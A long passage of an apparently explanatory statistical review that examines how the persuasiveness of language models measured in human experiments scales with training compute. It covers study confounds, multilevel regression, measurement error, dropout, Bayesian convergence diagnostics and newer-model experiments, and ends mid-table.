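For the seven developer post-trained models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a slope of +0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% credible interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This interval is more than three times as wide as the one for chat-tuned models, and it includes both a clear decline and a rise as steep as the chat-tuned slope of 1.83.

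To test whether the two slopes differ, the researchers fitted one regression to all 22 estimates and gave the developer post-trained models their own intercept and slope. The developer slope was lower by 1.39 points (0.11 to 2.72). In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues give the difference as 1.41 (0.13 to 2.76). Both figures are slightly smaller than 1.83 − 0.32 = 1.51 because the joint regression uses the same study terms for both groups of models. In the first study, where those terms are zero, its two lines are:

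| Models | Fitted line |
|---|---|
| Chat-tuned | effect = 0.64 + 1.73 × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10²¹) |
| Developer post-trained | effect = 7.16 + 0.34 × log₁₀(compute ÷ 10²¹) |

The lines cross at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Below that point, developer post-trained models are more persuasive than chat-tuned models with the same compute. At the compute of Qwen1.5-72B, the lines are 2.2 points apart, close to the 2.4-point difference between Alibaba's chat version and the researchers' own. At the compute of GPT-4o, the lines almost meet, and GPT-4o and Llama3-405B had similar effects in the first study.

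One interpretation is that commercial post-training made the smaller models much more persuasive but the largest ones hardly more persuasive. In that case, d in the formula above would be negative, and compute would increase persuasiveness even though the line is flat.

Diminishing returns to compute at the top of the range could also make the developer slope lower, even if all the models had identical post-training. Every developer post-trained model took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, while most of the chat-tuned ones took less.

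Errors in the compute estimates probably contribute a little. For GPT-4.5, Hackenburg and colleagues multiplied Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 by ten, based on comments by industry insiders. Random errors spread the points horizontally on the graph, which flattens the fitted line. But if the estimates are typically off by a factor of 2.2, the average error Epoch AI found for one of its methods, the slope would shrink by only about a fifth, far less than the difference between 1.8 and 0.3.

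The developer slope also depends heavily on which products each study included. An unweighted line through the developer post-trained models has a slope of +0.1 in the first study, +1.4 in the second and −0.7 in the third. The third study shows how much one product can affect the slope. The table gives the effect of each model in that study as released, without the reward model, compared with the control group.

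| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | log₁₀ of compute | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 25.58 | 8.62 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 25.58 | 11.76 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 26.32 | 10.51 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 26.67 | 9.05 |

The March and August releases of GPT-4o have the same compute, but the choice between them determines whether the trend across the three models is positive or negative. An unweighted line through the models rises by 0.74 points per tenfold increase in compute with only the August release, and falls by 2.37 points with only the March release.

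Chance differences between participants give each slope a margin of error of roughly 1 point, too small to explain the reversal. The main problem is that the three models cover only a twelvefold range of compute, so a large difference from another source easily outweighs the effect of compute. Over a wider range, a difference of the same size changes the slope less. If the smallest chat-tuned model in the first study had been 3.1 points more persuasive, an unweighted slope through that study's chat-tuned models would have fallen by only about 0.5.

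### What identical tuning does and doesn't solve

Because the chat-tuned models all had the same post-training, their slope is much better evidence about compute than the developer slope. But a large model may learn more than a small one from the same conversations, in which case the slope of 1.83 partly reflects this particular way of tuning models. The reward model roughly halved the large Llama's lead over the small one, which hints that the method matters, although that change could be due to chance.

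Differences between model families also remain. All the chat-tuned models below 7 × 10²³ FLOP are Alibaba's, and all those above 1.3 × 10²⁴ are Meta's. Where the families overlap in compute, Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B took almost the same amount to train, yet Qwen was 2.1 points more persuasive, with a margin of error of about 1.5. That gap is about as large as the expected gain from a tenfold increase in compute.

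Family differences don't seem to have created the upward slope. Simple unweighted lines through the ten chat-tuned models in the first study give these results:

| Models compared | Points per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| All ten, one intercept | 2.2 |
| Qwen only | 2.7 |
| Llama only | 2.1 |
| All ten, separate intercept for each family | 2.5 |

Comparing models only within their families makes the slope slightly steeper. But differences between families make the shape of the curve harder to judge. The chat-tuned models seem to gain less from each tenfold increase in compute at the top of the range, where all the models are Llamas. If persuasiveness rose in a straight line within each family, but Llama models were less persuasive than Qwen models at the same compute, the results would look much like a single curve that flattens.

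The gap between the families may come from how the companies used their compute. Qwen1.5-32B has four times as many parameters as Llama3-8B, but Meta trained Llama3-8B on nearly four times as much text. Among models with similar parameter counts, Llama3-8B was about as persuasive as Qwen1.5-7B (5.2 against 5.4 points), and Llama3-70B was more persuasive than Qwen1.5-72B (8.0 against 6.3).

In both of those pairs, the Llama model took more than four times as much compute, mostly because it was trained on more text. At the chat-tuned slope, that would give it an advantage of about 1.2 points. The average advantage was 0.7, with a margin of error of about 1.1, so it is unclear whether the extra text helped at all. Across all the chat-tuned models, the number of parameters varies about 800-fold, while the amount of training text varies less than sevenfold. The slope is therefore mainly evidence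 about the effect of making models larger, and a company that trained a model of the same size on ten times as much text might gain less than 1.83 points.

Researchers can also keep the pretrained model fixed and vary its post-training. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) did this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*. They randomly assigned each of 835 US adults to read either neutral texts or texts by one of four models on ten issues, such as whether to keep the penny in circulation. Three of the models were successive versions of the same Llama model, and the fourth was GPT-4. All the AI-written texts were personalized.

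Dalmiere and colleagues trained the first version on conspiracy articles. For the second, they added fine-tuning on persuasive arguments from Anthropic's 2024 experiment. For the third, they added preference optimization, which trains a model to favour the more persuasive of two arguments for the same claim.

Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased attitude change by 0.30 standard deviations, and preference optimization added only 0.03. With about 167 people per group, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.2. Pretraining compute can't explain the gain from fine-tuning, because the pretrained model was the same. But that gain may be exaggerated, because the starting model had just learned from conspiracy articles and may have argued poorly about the penny.

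GPT-4, which took an estimated 28 times as much compute to train as the Llama model, had no more effect than the neutral text. Since many other experiments have found GPT-4 persuasive, this result is probably due to the texts or the setting rather than the model's limits. Still, it shows that more training compute doesn't guarantee a larger effect.

### Comparing results from different studies

Combining several persuasion studies would add more models and a wider range of compute, but it would also add differences between the studies, as three of the main experiments show.

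| | Anthropic's experiment | Message study | Conversation study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of data or publication | 2024 | 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
| Format | One argument of about 250 words | One message of about 200 words | Conversation of about seven turns |
| Participants | 3,832 people | US adults | UK adults |
| Issues | 28 topics on which few people have settled views | 10 US policies | 10 UK issues, then 697 |
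| Answers | 1 to 7 | 0 to 100 | 0 to 100 |
| Control condition | Arguments against indisputable facts | No message | Conversation about a non-political subject |

In the conversation study, for example, people in the control group talked with an AI about subjects such as cats and dogs or printed and digital books. Both groups therefore had the experience of talking to a chatbot, unlike in a study whose control group reads nothing.

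These differences become a problem when they correlate with compute. Newer studies tend to test newer models, which usually took more compute to train, and to use conversations instead of single messages. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were each about 3 points more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. If small models appeared only in message studies, and models with 100 times as much compute appeared only in conversation studies, the change of format alone would make persuasiveness appear to rise by about 1.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, which is nearly as large as the slope the researchers are trying to measure.

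An invented example shows what happens when one line is fitted to two studies.

| Study | Compute (FLOP) | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| A, single messages | 10²³ | 5 |
| A, single messages | 10²⁴ | 6 |
| B, conversations | 10²⁵ | 10 |
| B, conversations | 10²⁶ | 11 |

Within each study, a tenfold increase in compute adds 1 point. Study B's effects are 10 and 11 points, 3 points higher than the 7 and 8 that study A's trend would predict, because people in study B had conversations. A single line through all four results has a slope of 2.2 points per tenfold increase because it includes the effect of conversation as well as compute.

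That slope is a weighted average of two comparisons. The slope within studies is 1. The slope between studies is 2.5, because the average effect rises from 5.5 to 10.5 while average compute grows a hundredfold. Each comparison's weight is the sum of the squared distances it covers on the logarithmic compute axis, which here comes to 1 within studies and 4 between them:

(1 × 1 + 4 × 2.5) ÷ (1 + 4) = 2.2

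Most of the pooled slope therefore comes from comparing people who read messages with people who had conversations.

### Giving each study its own intercept

The kind of multilevel model that the message study used for messages and issues can also allow for differences between studies. In its simplest form it is

effect = a + study intercept + b × log₁₀(compute) + remainder

In this random-intercept model, the study intercepts are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, and the residuals of individual AI models have standard deviation σ. This assumes that a study's intercept is unrelated to the compute of the AI models in it. If that is true, comparisons between studies provide useful information about the effect of compute, and it is reasonable to use some of that information in the estimate.

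In the example the assumption is false, because the study with the larger models also used the more persuasive format. The random-intercept model reduces the weight of the comparison between studies but doesn't remove it. When every study has n models, it multiplies that weight by

w = σ² ÷ (σ² + n × τ²)

With two models per study and σ = 1, the estimated slope in the example depends on τ as follows.

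| Standard deviation between studies (τ) | w | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.86 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 1.03 |

The estimate approaches the true value of 1 only when the model allows for extremely large differences between studies. Researchers also can't estimate τ well from only a few studies, so they won't know how much these differences have distorted the slope.

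Study fixed effects, as in the conversation study, prevent this leak by leaving comparisons between studies out of the slope, which is then exactly 1 in the example. Researchers who want to keep a multilevel model can instead split compute into two terms:

effect = a + b₁ × (log₁₀(compute) − study average) + b₂ × study average + study intercept + remainder

Here b₁ is the slope within studies (1 in the example) and b₂ is the slope between studies (2.5). A large gap between the two slopes suggests that the studies differ in other ways that correlate with compute.

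With either solution, a study that tests only one model contributes nothing to the estimate of the slope within studies. Neither solution can correct for differences between models in the same study, such as post-training. If compute matters more in conversations than in messages, the slope also needs to vary by study, and estimating that requires several models in each study.

Nobody seems to have published a multilevel model that combines persuasion studies by different teams and relates their effects to training compute. The closest is the meta-regression in the conversation study, but its three studies come from one team and share a country, a format and an opinion scale, so there were fewer differences between studies to correct for. An unweighted line through the 22 estimates has a slope of about 1.9 with or without a separate intercept for each study, so differences between the three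 studies explain little, if any, of the slope. The published slope of 1.59 is lower because the researchers' method gives precise estimates more weight and outliers less influence.

Persuasion researchers already use similar methods for other questions. In their comparison of AI with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues used a regression with random intercepts for persuaders and participants to combine studies. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with study fixed effects. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) uses a multilevel model to combine the effects of warnings about AI persuasion, with a correction for estimates that share a control group. Neither analysis estimates how persuasiveness changes with compute, but the same methods would work for that if enough studies each tested several models.

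### The meta-analysis of AI and human persuaders

Most published studies don't separate the effect of compute from other explanations, as *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* shows. Its seven studies, with 17,422 participants, provide 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders. The researchers converted each comparison to Hedges' g, the difference between the AI and human results in standard deviations, with a small correction for sample size. On average, AI and humans were about equally persuasive (g = 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09).

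The results varied a lot between studies, and chance differences between participants could not explain about 76% of the variation, a share known as I². The researchers tested whether the generation of the model, the format (single message or conversation) or the subject explained the differences. None of these made a significant difference on its own, but together they explained 82% of the variation between studies, and I² fell to 36%.

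Adjusting for format and subject also changed the sign of the comparison between generations. Before adjustment, GPT-3 models did 0.06 standard deviations worse than GPT-4 models relative to humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After adjustment, they did 0.22 standard deviations better (0.02 to 0.42). Taken at face value, the adjusted result means the older models, which took less compute to train, were more persuasive.

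The data are too limited to support that conclusion. All five GPT-3 comparisons used single messages, and all three Claude comparisons used conversations. GPT-4 appears in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages about health. The 12 comparisons cover only seven combinations of generation, format and subject, and the regression estimates six coefficients from them. The researchers warn that it may be overfitting, meaning that it fits chance features of these particular studies.

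Judging by the list of included studies, single messages about health are the only setting in which both GPT-3 and GPT-4 appear. The reversed result therefore depends almost entirely on comparing two studies. In one, people rated how effective GPT-3's pro-vaccination messages seemed, while in the other, researchers measured people's support for policies and their intentions after they read health stories by GPT-4. A difference between the studies' results could easily come from what the researchers measured.

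Comparing a model with humans is also a poor way to measure its persuasiveness, because the result depends on which humans are chosen. A model that moves opinion by 8 points would seem impressive compared with a writer who moves it by 5, but weak compared with an expert who moves it by 10. To study compute, researchers need to measure each model's effect against a control group.

Adding compute as a variable to the meta-analysis wouldn't solve these problems. Six of the seven studies tested just one model. The seventh used GPT-3 in one experiment and GPT-3.5 in another, so with study fixed effects, the estimated effect of compute would depend entirely on those two models. The trend over time is no more informative. As the researchers added later studies, the average result moved from AI being somewhat less persuasive than humans to about equally persuasive. They caution that this may reflect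 the growing use of conversations and personalization rather than better models.

### Experiments that would isolate compute

The most controlled test would compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points during pretraining. A copy saved a tenth of the way through has used a tenth of the compute, but it has the same developer, design and number of parameters as the finished model. If the training text comes in random order, its quality is the same too. Researchers could give every copy the same chat-tuning and then measure their persuasiveness in one experiment.

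Using checkpoints will make the slope of persuasiveness against compute too steep. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters towards the end of training, which improves the finished model. A checkpoint from the middle of the run hasn't had this benefit, so it will be worse than a model whose developer had planned to stop there. Finishing each checkpoint with its own short period of shrinking adjustments would largely correct this.

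Checkpoints of a model differ only in how much text it has been trained on, so a second set of models should differ in the number of parameters, as Meta's Llama models already do. Researchers could also compare models trained with equal compute, some with more parameters and others with more text. If those models differed in persuasiveness, total compute would be too crude a measure for forecasting it.

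To separate the effects of compute and post-training, researchers could combine every pretrained model with every type of post-training. The conversation study did this with only two sizes of Llama. Five sizes and three types of post-training would make 15 versions. With about 1,100 people per version, as for many of the models in the first study, the experiment would need about 16,500 participants plus a control group, far fewer than the conversation study had in total. The experiment would show whether compute adds the same number of points under every type of post-training.

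Such an experiment should report refusals and reply lengths for every version. The first round would measure the full advantage of larger models, and a second round with a length limit could show how much of that advantage depends on writing more.

Separate teams could make their results easier to combine by testing some of the same models, as Hackenburg and colleagues did by using the August 2024 release of GPT-4o in all three of their own studies. If the teams shared both a small and a large model, they could also test whether scale matters equally in different countries and formats.

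Researchers can do most of this work with open models, but those models aren't enough to test the effect of compute at the top of the range. Outsiders can't give GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 the same chat-tuning as a smaller model because OpenAI and xAI haven't released the pretrained versions.

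## How certain the estimates are, and how convergence is checked

The slope for all models in the conversation study is 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a 95% credible interval from 1.07 to 2.13. The interval accounts for chance differences between participants and for differences between models that compute doesn't explain, but not for errors in the compute figures or the choice of political issues, so the real uncertainty is larger.

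| Source of uncertainty | How it affects the slope | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | A model's measured effect differs from its true effect by chance | More people per model |
| Messages | A model may happen to write unusually good or bad ones | More messages per model |
| Issues | Scale may matter more on some issues than on others | More issues |
| Models | Models with the same compute differ in persuasiveness | More models |
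| Studies | Dates, materials and participants differ | Several models in every study |
| Compute figures | Some models sit in the wrong place on the horizontal axis | Published training details |

A model's estimated persuasiveness depends partly on which messages it happened to write. This matters mainly in the message study, where 30 messages represent each model. The persuasiveness of messages by the same model on the same issue has a standard deviation of 3.42 points. This variation alone gives a model's average a standard error of about 3.42 ÷ √30 = 0.6 points, however many people read the messages. In the conversation study, models wrote new replies for every participant, so the variation averages out as more people take part.

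### Why 76,977 people are not enough

Little of the uncertainty comes from participants. In an unweighted fit to the 22 published estimates, with a separate intercept for each study, the estimates scatter around the fitted lines with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points. Chance differences between participants would alone produce a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points. Because variances add, real differences between models must have a standard deviation of about √(1.3² − 0.5²) = 1.2 points.

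Doubling the number of participants would halve the smaller of these two variances and leave the larger one unchanged, so the margin of error on the slope would shrink by about 4%. Doubling the number of models over the same range of compute would shrink it by about 29%. The published margin is ±0.5 points, but the published standard errors imply that it would be about ±0.2 points if compute explained every real difference between models in the same study.

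The unweighted slope stays between 1.8 and 2.0 when any one of the 22 estimates is left out, so it does not depend on any single result. But the estimates are not fully independent. Three come from the same release of GPT-4o, and nine come from Qwen models, which may share strengths or weaknesses. The regression, as Hackenburg and colleagues describe it, has no term for model families or repeated models, so the true margin of error is probably somewhat wider than the published one.

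### The shared control group

Models in the same part of the conversation study share a control group, as messages on the same issue do in the message study. Their estimated effects therefore share an error:

covariance of two models' effects = variance of the control group's mean

The two GPT-4o releases in the third study show how large this shared error can be. Their effects have standard errors of 0.41 and 0.43 points. If the errors were independent, the difference between the releases would have a standard error of √(0.41² + 0.43²) = 0.59. The direct comparison, which doesn't use the control group, has a standard error of 0.43, which implies that the errors of the two effects correlate at about 0.5. The control group contributes about half the variance of each estimate because it had 1,074 people, compared with roughly 2,700 for each release without the reward model.

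As in the message study, the shared error hardly affects the slope. It matters more for estimates of how far a model moves opinion, such as the projected baseline of 10.6 points for frontier models. A larger control group would make those estimates more precise.

### The average issue and the next issue

In the message study, the average slope was 1.26 points per natural-log unit of parameters, with a standard deviation of 0.87 between issues. These numbers answer two different questions, one about the average over many issues and one about a single new issue. For a new issue, ignoring the uncertainty in the average, the 95% range is

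1.26 ± 1.96 × 0.87 = −0.4 to 3.0

| Quantity | Points per natural-log unit | Points per tenfold increase in parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average slope, 95% interval | 0.65 to 1.87 | 1.5 to 4.3 |
| Slope on a new issue, 95% range | −0.4 to 3.0 | −1.0 to 6.8 |

Testing more issues would keep narrowing the interval for the average, but the range for a new issue would still be at least as wide as the real variation between issues. Hackenburg and colleagues plot a prediction band for a new issue around their average line.

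Someone planning a campaign about one policy needs the wider range. That range includes zero, so the study gives strong evidence that larger models are more persuasive on average, but weaker evidence that they will be more persuasive on a new issue. The estimated probability of a negative slope is about 7%, but this assumes that slopes follow a bell curve, which is hard to check with only ten issues.

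Ten issues also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.56. The range for a new issue would be 0.2 to 2.3 if the standard deviation were at the low end of that interval, and −1.8 to 4.3 if it were at the high end. Allowing for uncertainty in the average makes much less difference, widening the original range to about −0.6 to 3.1.

Variation between issues also causes most of the uncertainty in the average slope. With ten issues, it contributes a standard error of 0.87 ÷ √10 = 0.28, and the total standard error is about 0.31. The conversation study's intervals don't include this variation, because the researchers averaged each model's effect over issues before fitting the line. The study's interval for chat-tuned models, 1.42 to 2.25, therefore applies only to the issues in the experiments.

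If slopes varied between issues in the same proportion in the conversation study, and all its chat-tuned estimates came from ten issues, the interval for UK issues in general would be about 0.9 to 2.7. That is roughly twice as wide, but the slope would still be clearly positive. The interval is slightly too wide, because two of the twelve estimates come from the longer list of 697 issues.

Forecasts for individual models need a wider range too. In the conversation study's population of models, the line predicts that a model with ten times the compute of another will be 1.59 points more persuasive. But if the persuasiveness of models with equal compute has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the larger model would be less persuasive about one time in six. Among chat-tuned models, where the standard deviation is about 0.7 points and the slope is steeper, this would happen about one time in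 25.

### Errors in the compute figures

Random errors in the compute figures flatten the fitted line, an effect called attenuation. When the errors have nothing to do with the models' true compute or persuasiveness, the expected slope is

fitted slope = true slope × V ÷ (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true logarithms of compute and E is the variance of the errors.

If compute figures are typically wrong by a factor of three, E is 0.48², or 0.23, because the base-10 logarithm of 3 is 0.48. The next table uses the published compute figures to approximate V for two groups of models, and shows the slope that would be estimated for each group if the true slope were 1.83.

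| Models | V | V ÷ (V + E) | Slope that researchers would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chat-tuned models in the first study | 1.10 | 0.83 | 1.5 |
| Four releases in the third study | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.9 |

The same errors reduce the slope by about a sixth across the wide range and by half among the frontier models, because those models differ so little in compute. The chat-tuned row is included only for comparison, since the compute figures for chat-tuned models have very little error.

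In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues give two very different estimates of GPT-4o's training compute. In the main table, they use Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In a supplementary table that sorts the first study's models into size classes, they list 1.53 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on an assumed 1.7 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. The second figure is four times the first and would place GPT-4o close to GPT-4.5 on the logarithmic axis.

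Using the larger figure lowers the unweighted slope through all 22 estimates from 1.9 to 1.8. In the third study, it changes the slope through the four releases from −0.7 to −2.5, but neither of those two slopes is a sound estimate of the effect of compute.

The attenuation formula applies only to random errors. If every compute estimate were too high by the same factor, the fitted line would shift sideways but keep its slope. If an estimation method overstated compute for more capable models, and those models were also more persuasive, the errors would not be random, and the fitted slope could be too steep or too shallow.

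### People who leave partway through

Some models drove away more people than others. In the first study, 10.6% of the people assigned to Qwen1.5-0.5B left before giving a final opinion, compared with 3.1% of the control group. Some other rates were:

| Study | Model | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen1.5-1.8B | 5.7% |
| 1 | Llama3-8B | 5.9% |
| 1 | Qwen1.5-32B | 2.4% |
| 1 | Llama3-405B | 2.6% |
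| 2 | GPT-4.5 | 4.9% |
| 2 | Control group | 1.5% |
| 3 | Grok-3 | 4.5% |
| 3 | Control group | 2.0% |

Dropout varied significantly between models in all three studies (p < 0.001 in each), so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. It did not vary significantly between prompts. People plausibly quit talking to the smallest model because the conversation was incoherent. If those who left were also the least persuaded, the results from those who stayed overstate how persuasive the model was.

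To check whether dropout affected the results, Hackenburg and colleagues filled in each dropout's missing final opinion with their earlier one. This imputation assumes that the conversation had no effect on anyone who left. Qwen1.5-0.5B's effect fell from 1.24 to 1.13 points, Llama3-405B's from 8.70 to 8.46, and GPT-4.5's in the second study from 11.42 to 10.95. Because effects fell at both ends of the range, the slopes hardly changed.

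The rule could be wrong in either direction. About 79 people assigned to Qwen1.5-0.5B dropped out. If they had all moved 10 points towards the model's side, its effect would have been about 2.2 points, and an unweighted line through the first study's ten chat-tuned models would have been less than 0.2 points shallower. If they had all moved 10 points the other way, the effect would have been almost zero and the line slightly steeper. Dropout therefore can't explain the rise in persuasiveness with compute unless the people who left reacted much more strongly than this.

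The message study had no earlier opinions to fill in, but its low dropout rate makes a large bias unlikely.

### Fitting a regression by drawing samples

The conversation study's regressions are Bayesian, so their result is a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of every possible combination of intercept, slope and study terms after taking the data into account. By Bayes' rule,

posterior probability ∝ probability of the data × prior probability

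where ∝ means "is proportional to" and the prior describes what values seemed plausible before the experiment. For most regressions of this kind, no simple formula gives the average slope or its credible interval.

Software draws thousands of samples from the posterior distribution. Each sample is a complete set of parameter values, for example an intercept of 1.2, a slope of 1.65 and two study terms. The average of the sampled slopes is the estimate, and the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 2.5% is the 95% credible interval. Hackenburg and colleagues summarize their regressions this way and cite brms, an R package that fits regressions with the statistics program Stan.

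Stan produces a chain of draws, each generated from the one before. The first draws depend on where the chain began, so Stan discards a warm-up period. The chain has converged if it then visits each region of parameter values in proportion to its posterior probability. Nobody can prove convergence from a finite number of draws, but running several chains from different starting points reveals many failures. Converged chains should produce the same estimates, apart from small random differences.

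### R-hat and the effective sample size

R-hat compares the differences between chains with the variation inside them. In its basic form,

R-hat = √[((n − 1) ÷ n × W + B) ÷ W]

where n is the number of draws per chain, W is the average variance within a chain, and B is the variance of the chains' means. (Some textbooks use B for n times that variance.) When the chains agree, B is close to zero and R-hat is close to 1.

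Suppose that four chains of 1,000 draws have average slopes of 1.49, 1.57, 1.61 and 1.69. The variance of these means is about 0.007. If the variance within chains is 0.07, then

R-hat = √[(0.999 × 0.07 + 0.007) ÷ 0.07] ≈ 1.05

The usual limit is 1.01, so these chains fail the test even though their means look similar. For them to pass, the standard deviation of their means would have to fall from about 0.08 to about 0.04. Current software splits each chain in half, because all the chains could drift in the same direction and still have equal means. It also uses the ranks of the draws, which makes the test more reliable when a few values are extreme.

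A chain can converge and still provide little information, because neighbouring draws resemble each other. The effective sample size is the number of independent draws that would estimate the average equally well:

effective sample size = draws ÷ (1 + 2 × sum of the autocorrelations)

An autocorrelation is the correlation between draws a given number of steps apart. If neighbouring draws correlate at 0.9 and the correlation is multiplied by 0.9 at each further step, the autocorrelations add up to 9. Then 4,000 draws give about as much information as 4,000 ÷ (1 + 2 × 9), or about 210, independent draws. A common minimum for four chains is the equivalent of 400 independent draws.

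Software reports a "bulk" figure for the centre of the distribution and a "tail" figure for its ends, which determine the credible interval. The supplement to the conversation study gives these results:

| Regression | Quantity | Estimate | R-hat | Bulk effective sample size | Tail effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models | Slope | 1.59 | 1.00 | 9,375 | 8,024 |
| Chat-tuned | Slope | 1.83 | 1.00 | 6,682 | 5,956 |
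| Developer post-trained | Slope | 0.32 | 1.00 | 9,126 | 6,445 |
| Both groups together | Developer slope minus chat-tuned slope | −1.39 | 1.00 | 1,482 | 1,553 |

The convergence diagnostics are all good. The error from using a limited number of draws is a quantity's posterior standard deviation divided by the square root of its bulk effective sample size. For the slope across all models, this is 0.27 ÷ √9,375, or about 0.003 points, which is negligible compared with the 0.27-point uncertainty about the slope itself.

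The sampling error for the difference between the two slopes is about 0.017 points, so two runs of the program would typically differ by about 0.02. This probably explains why Hackenburg and colleagues give the difference as −1.41 in the preprint and −1.39 in the accepted version. The correlation between information density and persuasion, which has an even smaller effective sample size, also changed, from 0.76 to 0.77. The slopes with larger effective sample sizes stayed the same to two decimal places.

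### Divergent transitions and trace plots

R-hat can look fine when every chain has missed the same region, but Stan has another warning for this. To find the next draw, Stan simulates, in small steps, a ball rolling across a landscape where more probable values lie lower. Where the landscape curves sharply, the steps may be too long, and the simulated path can stray far from the correct one. Stan reports this as a divergent transition. Even a few can mean that the chains are missing a narrow but important region, which would bias the estimates. Shorter steps sometimes solve the problem.

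Researchers can inspect the chains directly with trace plots, which show the sampled values in order, with one line per chain. If the chains have converged, their lines overlap in a dense horizontal band. A steady drift suggests that the warm-up was too short, a long flat stretch means a chain got stuck, and separate bands mean the chains are sampling different ranges of values.

The supplement does not report divergent transitions, trace plots or priors for the regressions on compute. It gives R-hat and effective sample sizes for the straight lines but not for the flexible curves in the ELPD comparison. Hackenburg and colleagues have published their aggregated data and analysis code, so other researchers can rerun the regressions and check these diagnostics. A straight line with two study terms is easy for Stan to fit, so undetected sampling problems seem unlikely there. Diagnostics for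 the flexible curves would be more informative, because those curves have more parameters to estimate from the same few models.

Convergence shows that the program has fitted the chosen regression properly, but that regression may still be the wrong one. A single line fitted to studies that used different formats could have an R-hat of 1.00 and thousands of effective draws, and its slope would still mix the effect of conversation with the effect of compute. The slope for developer post-trained models also passes every reported convergence test, although it depends heavily on which products the researchers included.

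### Estimating variation from three or four studies

Convergence problems are more likely in a multilevel model that estimates how much studies differ. Suppose three studies have intercepts with a standard deviation of 1 point. Even if researchers knew each intercept exactly, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation among such studies would run from 0.5 to 6.3 points. The interval would run from 0.6 to 3.7 points with four studies and from 0.7 to 1.8 points with ten.

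With so little information in the data, the estimate of how much studies differ depends largely on the prior. A prior concentrated on small differences will produce a small estimate, while one that allows differences of 20 points will leave much more probability on large ones. The choice of prior also affects the estimated slope on compute, because it changes how heavily the model weights comparisons between studies.

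The posterior distribution in such a model is often shaped like a funnel, because the study intercepts can take many values when the standard deviation between studies is large but must all be close to zero when the standard deviation is. Sampling steps that suit the wide part of the funnel are too long for the narrow part, so Stan produces divergent transitions and samples small standard deviations too rarely.

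The usual remedy is reparameterization, writing the same model in different terms. Instead of sampling each study's intercept directly, Stan samples a standardized value z and calculates

study intercept = τ × z

where τ is the standard deviation between studies and z has a standard deviation of 1. The prior range of z is the same whether τ is large or small, so the sampler no longer has to squeeze into the narrow end. The model and its priors haven't changed, and a perfect sampler would give the same answer either way. This version works best when each study provides little information. With a lot of data per study, sampling the intercepts directly can work better.

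Reparameterization leaves the result just as dependent on the prior. To check the prior, researchers can simulate data from it alone and see whether the simulated values are plausible. A prior that often produces persuasive effects of 300 points on a 100-point scale is clearly too wide. Researchers can also refit the regression with several reasonable priors and report how much the slope changes.

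The conversation study avoids most of this difficulty by giving each study a fixed intercept, so it has no standard deviation between studies to estimate. A prior on the slope could still matter when the data are weak. In a rough test that assumes the published slopes reflect the data alone, adding a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point would lower the slope for all models only from 1.59 to 1.48. For developer post-trained models, it would lower the slope from 0.32 to 0.20 and shrink the margin of error from about 1.5 points to 1.2 without any new data.

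## Whether the trend extends to newer models

GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, the largest models in the conversation study, both came out in early 2025. Several newer generations have followed, and researchers have measured how persuasive some of them are to people. Placing these models on the curve also requires their training compute, which the companies behind the leading models do not publish.

### Human experiments on newer models

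Chen and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 in two experiments with a total of 19,145 people. The first, in August 2025, compared Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The second, in November, compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. Participants talked with a model about raising the US federal minimum wage to $15 or about letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition. In the second experiment, the model always argued against the participant's existing view.

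Some conversations used a plain instruction to persuade, and others used the information prompt from the conversation study. For the second experiment, the table shows how many percentage points each model added to the share of people who sided with it.

| Model | Both prompts | Plain prompt | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
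| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These figures measure how many people ended up on the model's side, while the conversation study measured average movement on a 100-point scale, so the two results can't be plotted together. The ranking also depends on the prompt. Claude came first overall, but GPT-5 came first with the plain prompt. The information prompt, which had worked best in the conversation study, almost halved GPT-5's effect. Even if the compute of all four models were public, a trend line of persuasiveness against compute could slope up with one prompt and down with the other.

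Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that the new models beat campaign advertisements, which an older Claude model had only matched in earlier research. On immigration, for example, the models in the first experiment moved 20.3% of people to their side, compared with 13.5% for a 30- to 60-second video advertisement. But the experiments did not vary capability while holding other things constant. xAI reports that Grok 4 scored about twice as high as OpenAI's older o3 on a broad test of expert knowledge, yet Grok 4 was the least persuasive model in the second experiment.

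Both experiments tested Grok 4, so it can serve as a baseline for measuring the other companies' progress. The next table shows how far each company's model was ahead of Grok 4 in the first experiment, averaged over the two issues.

| Company | Older model's lead (points) | Newer model's lead (points) | Change |
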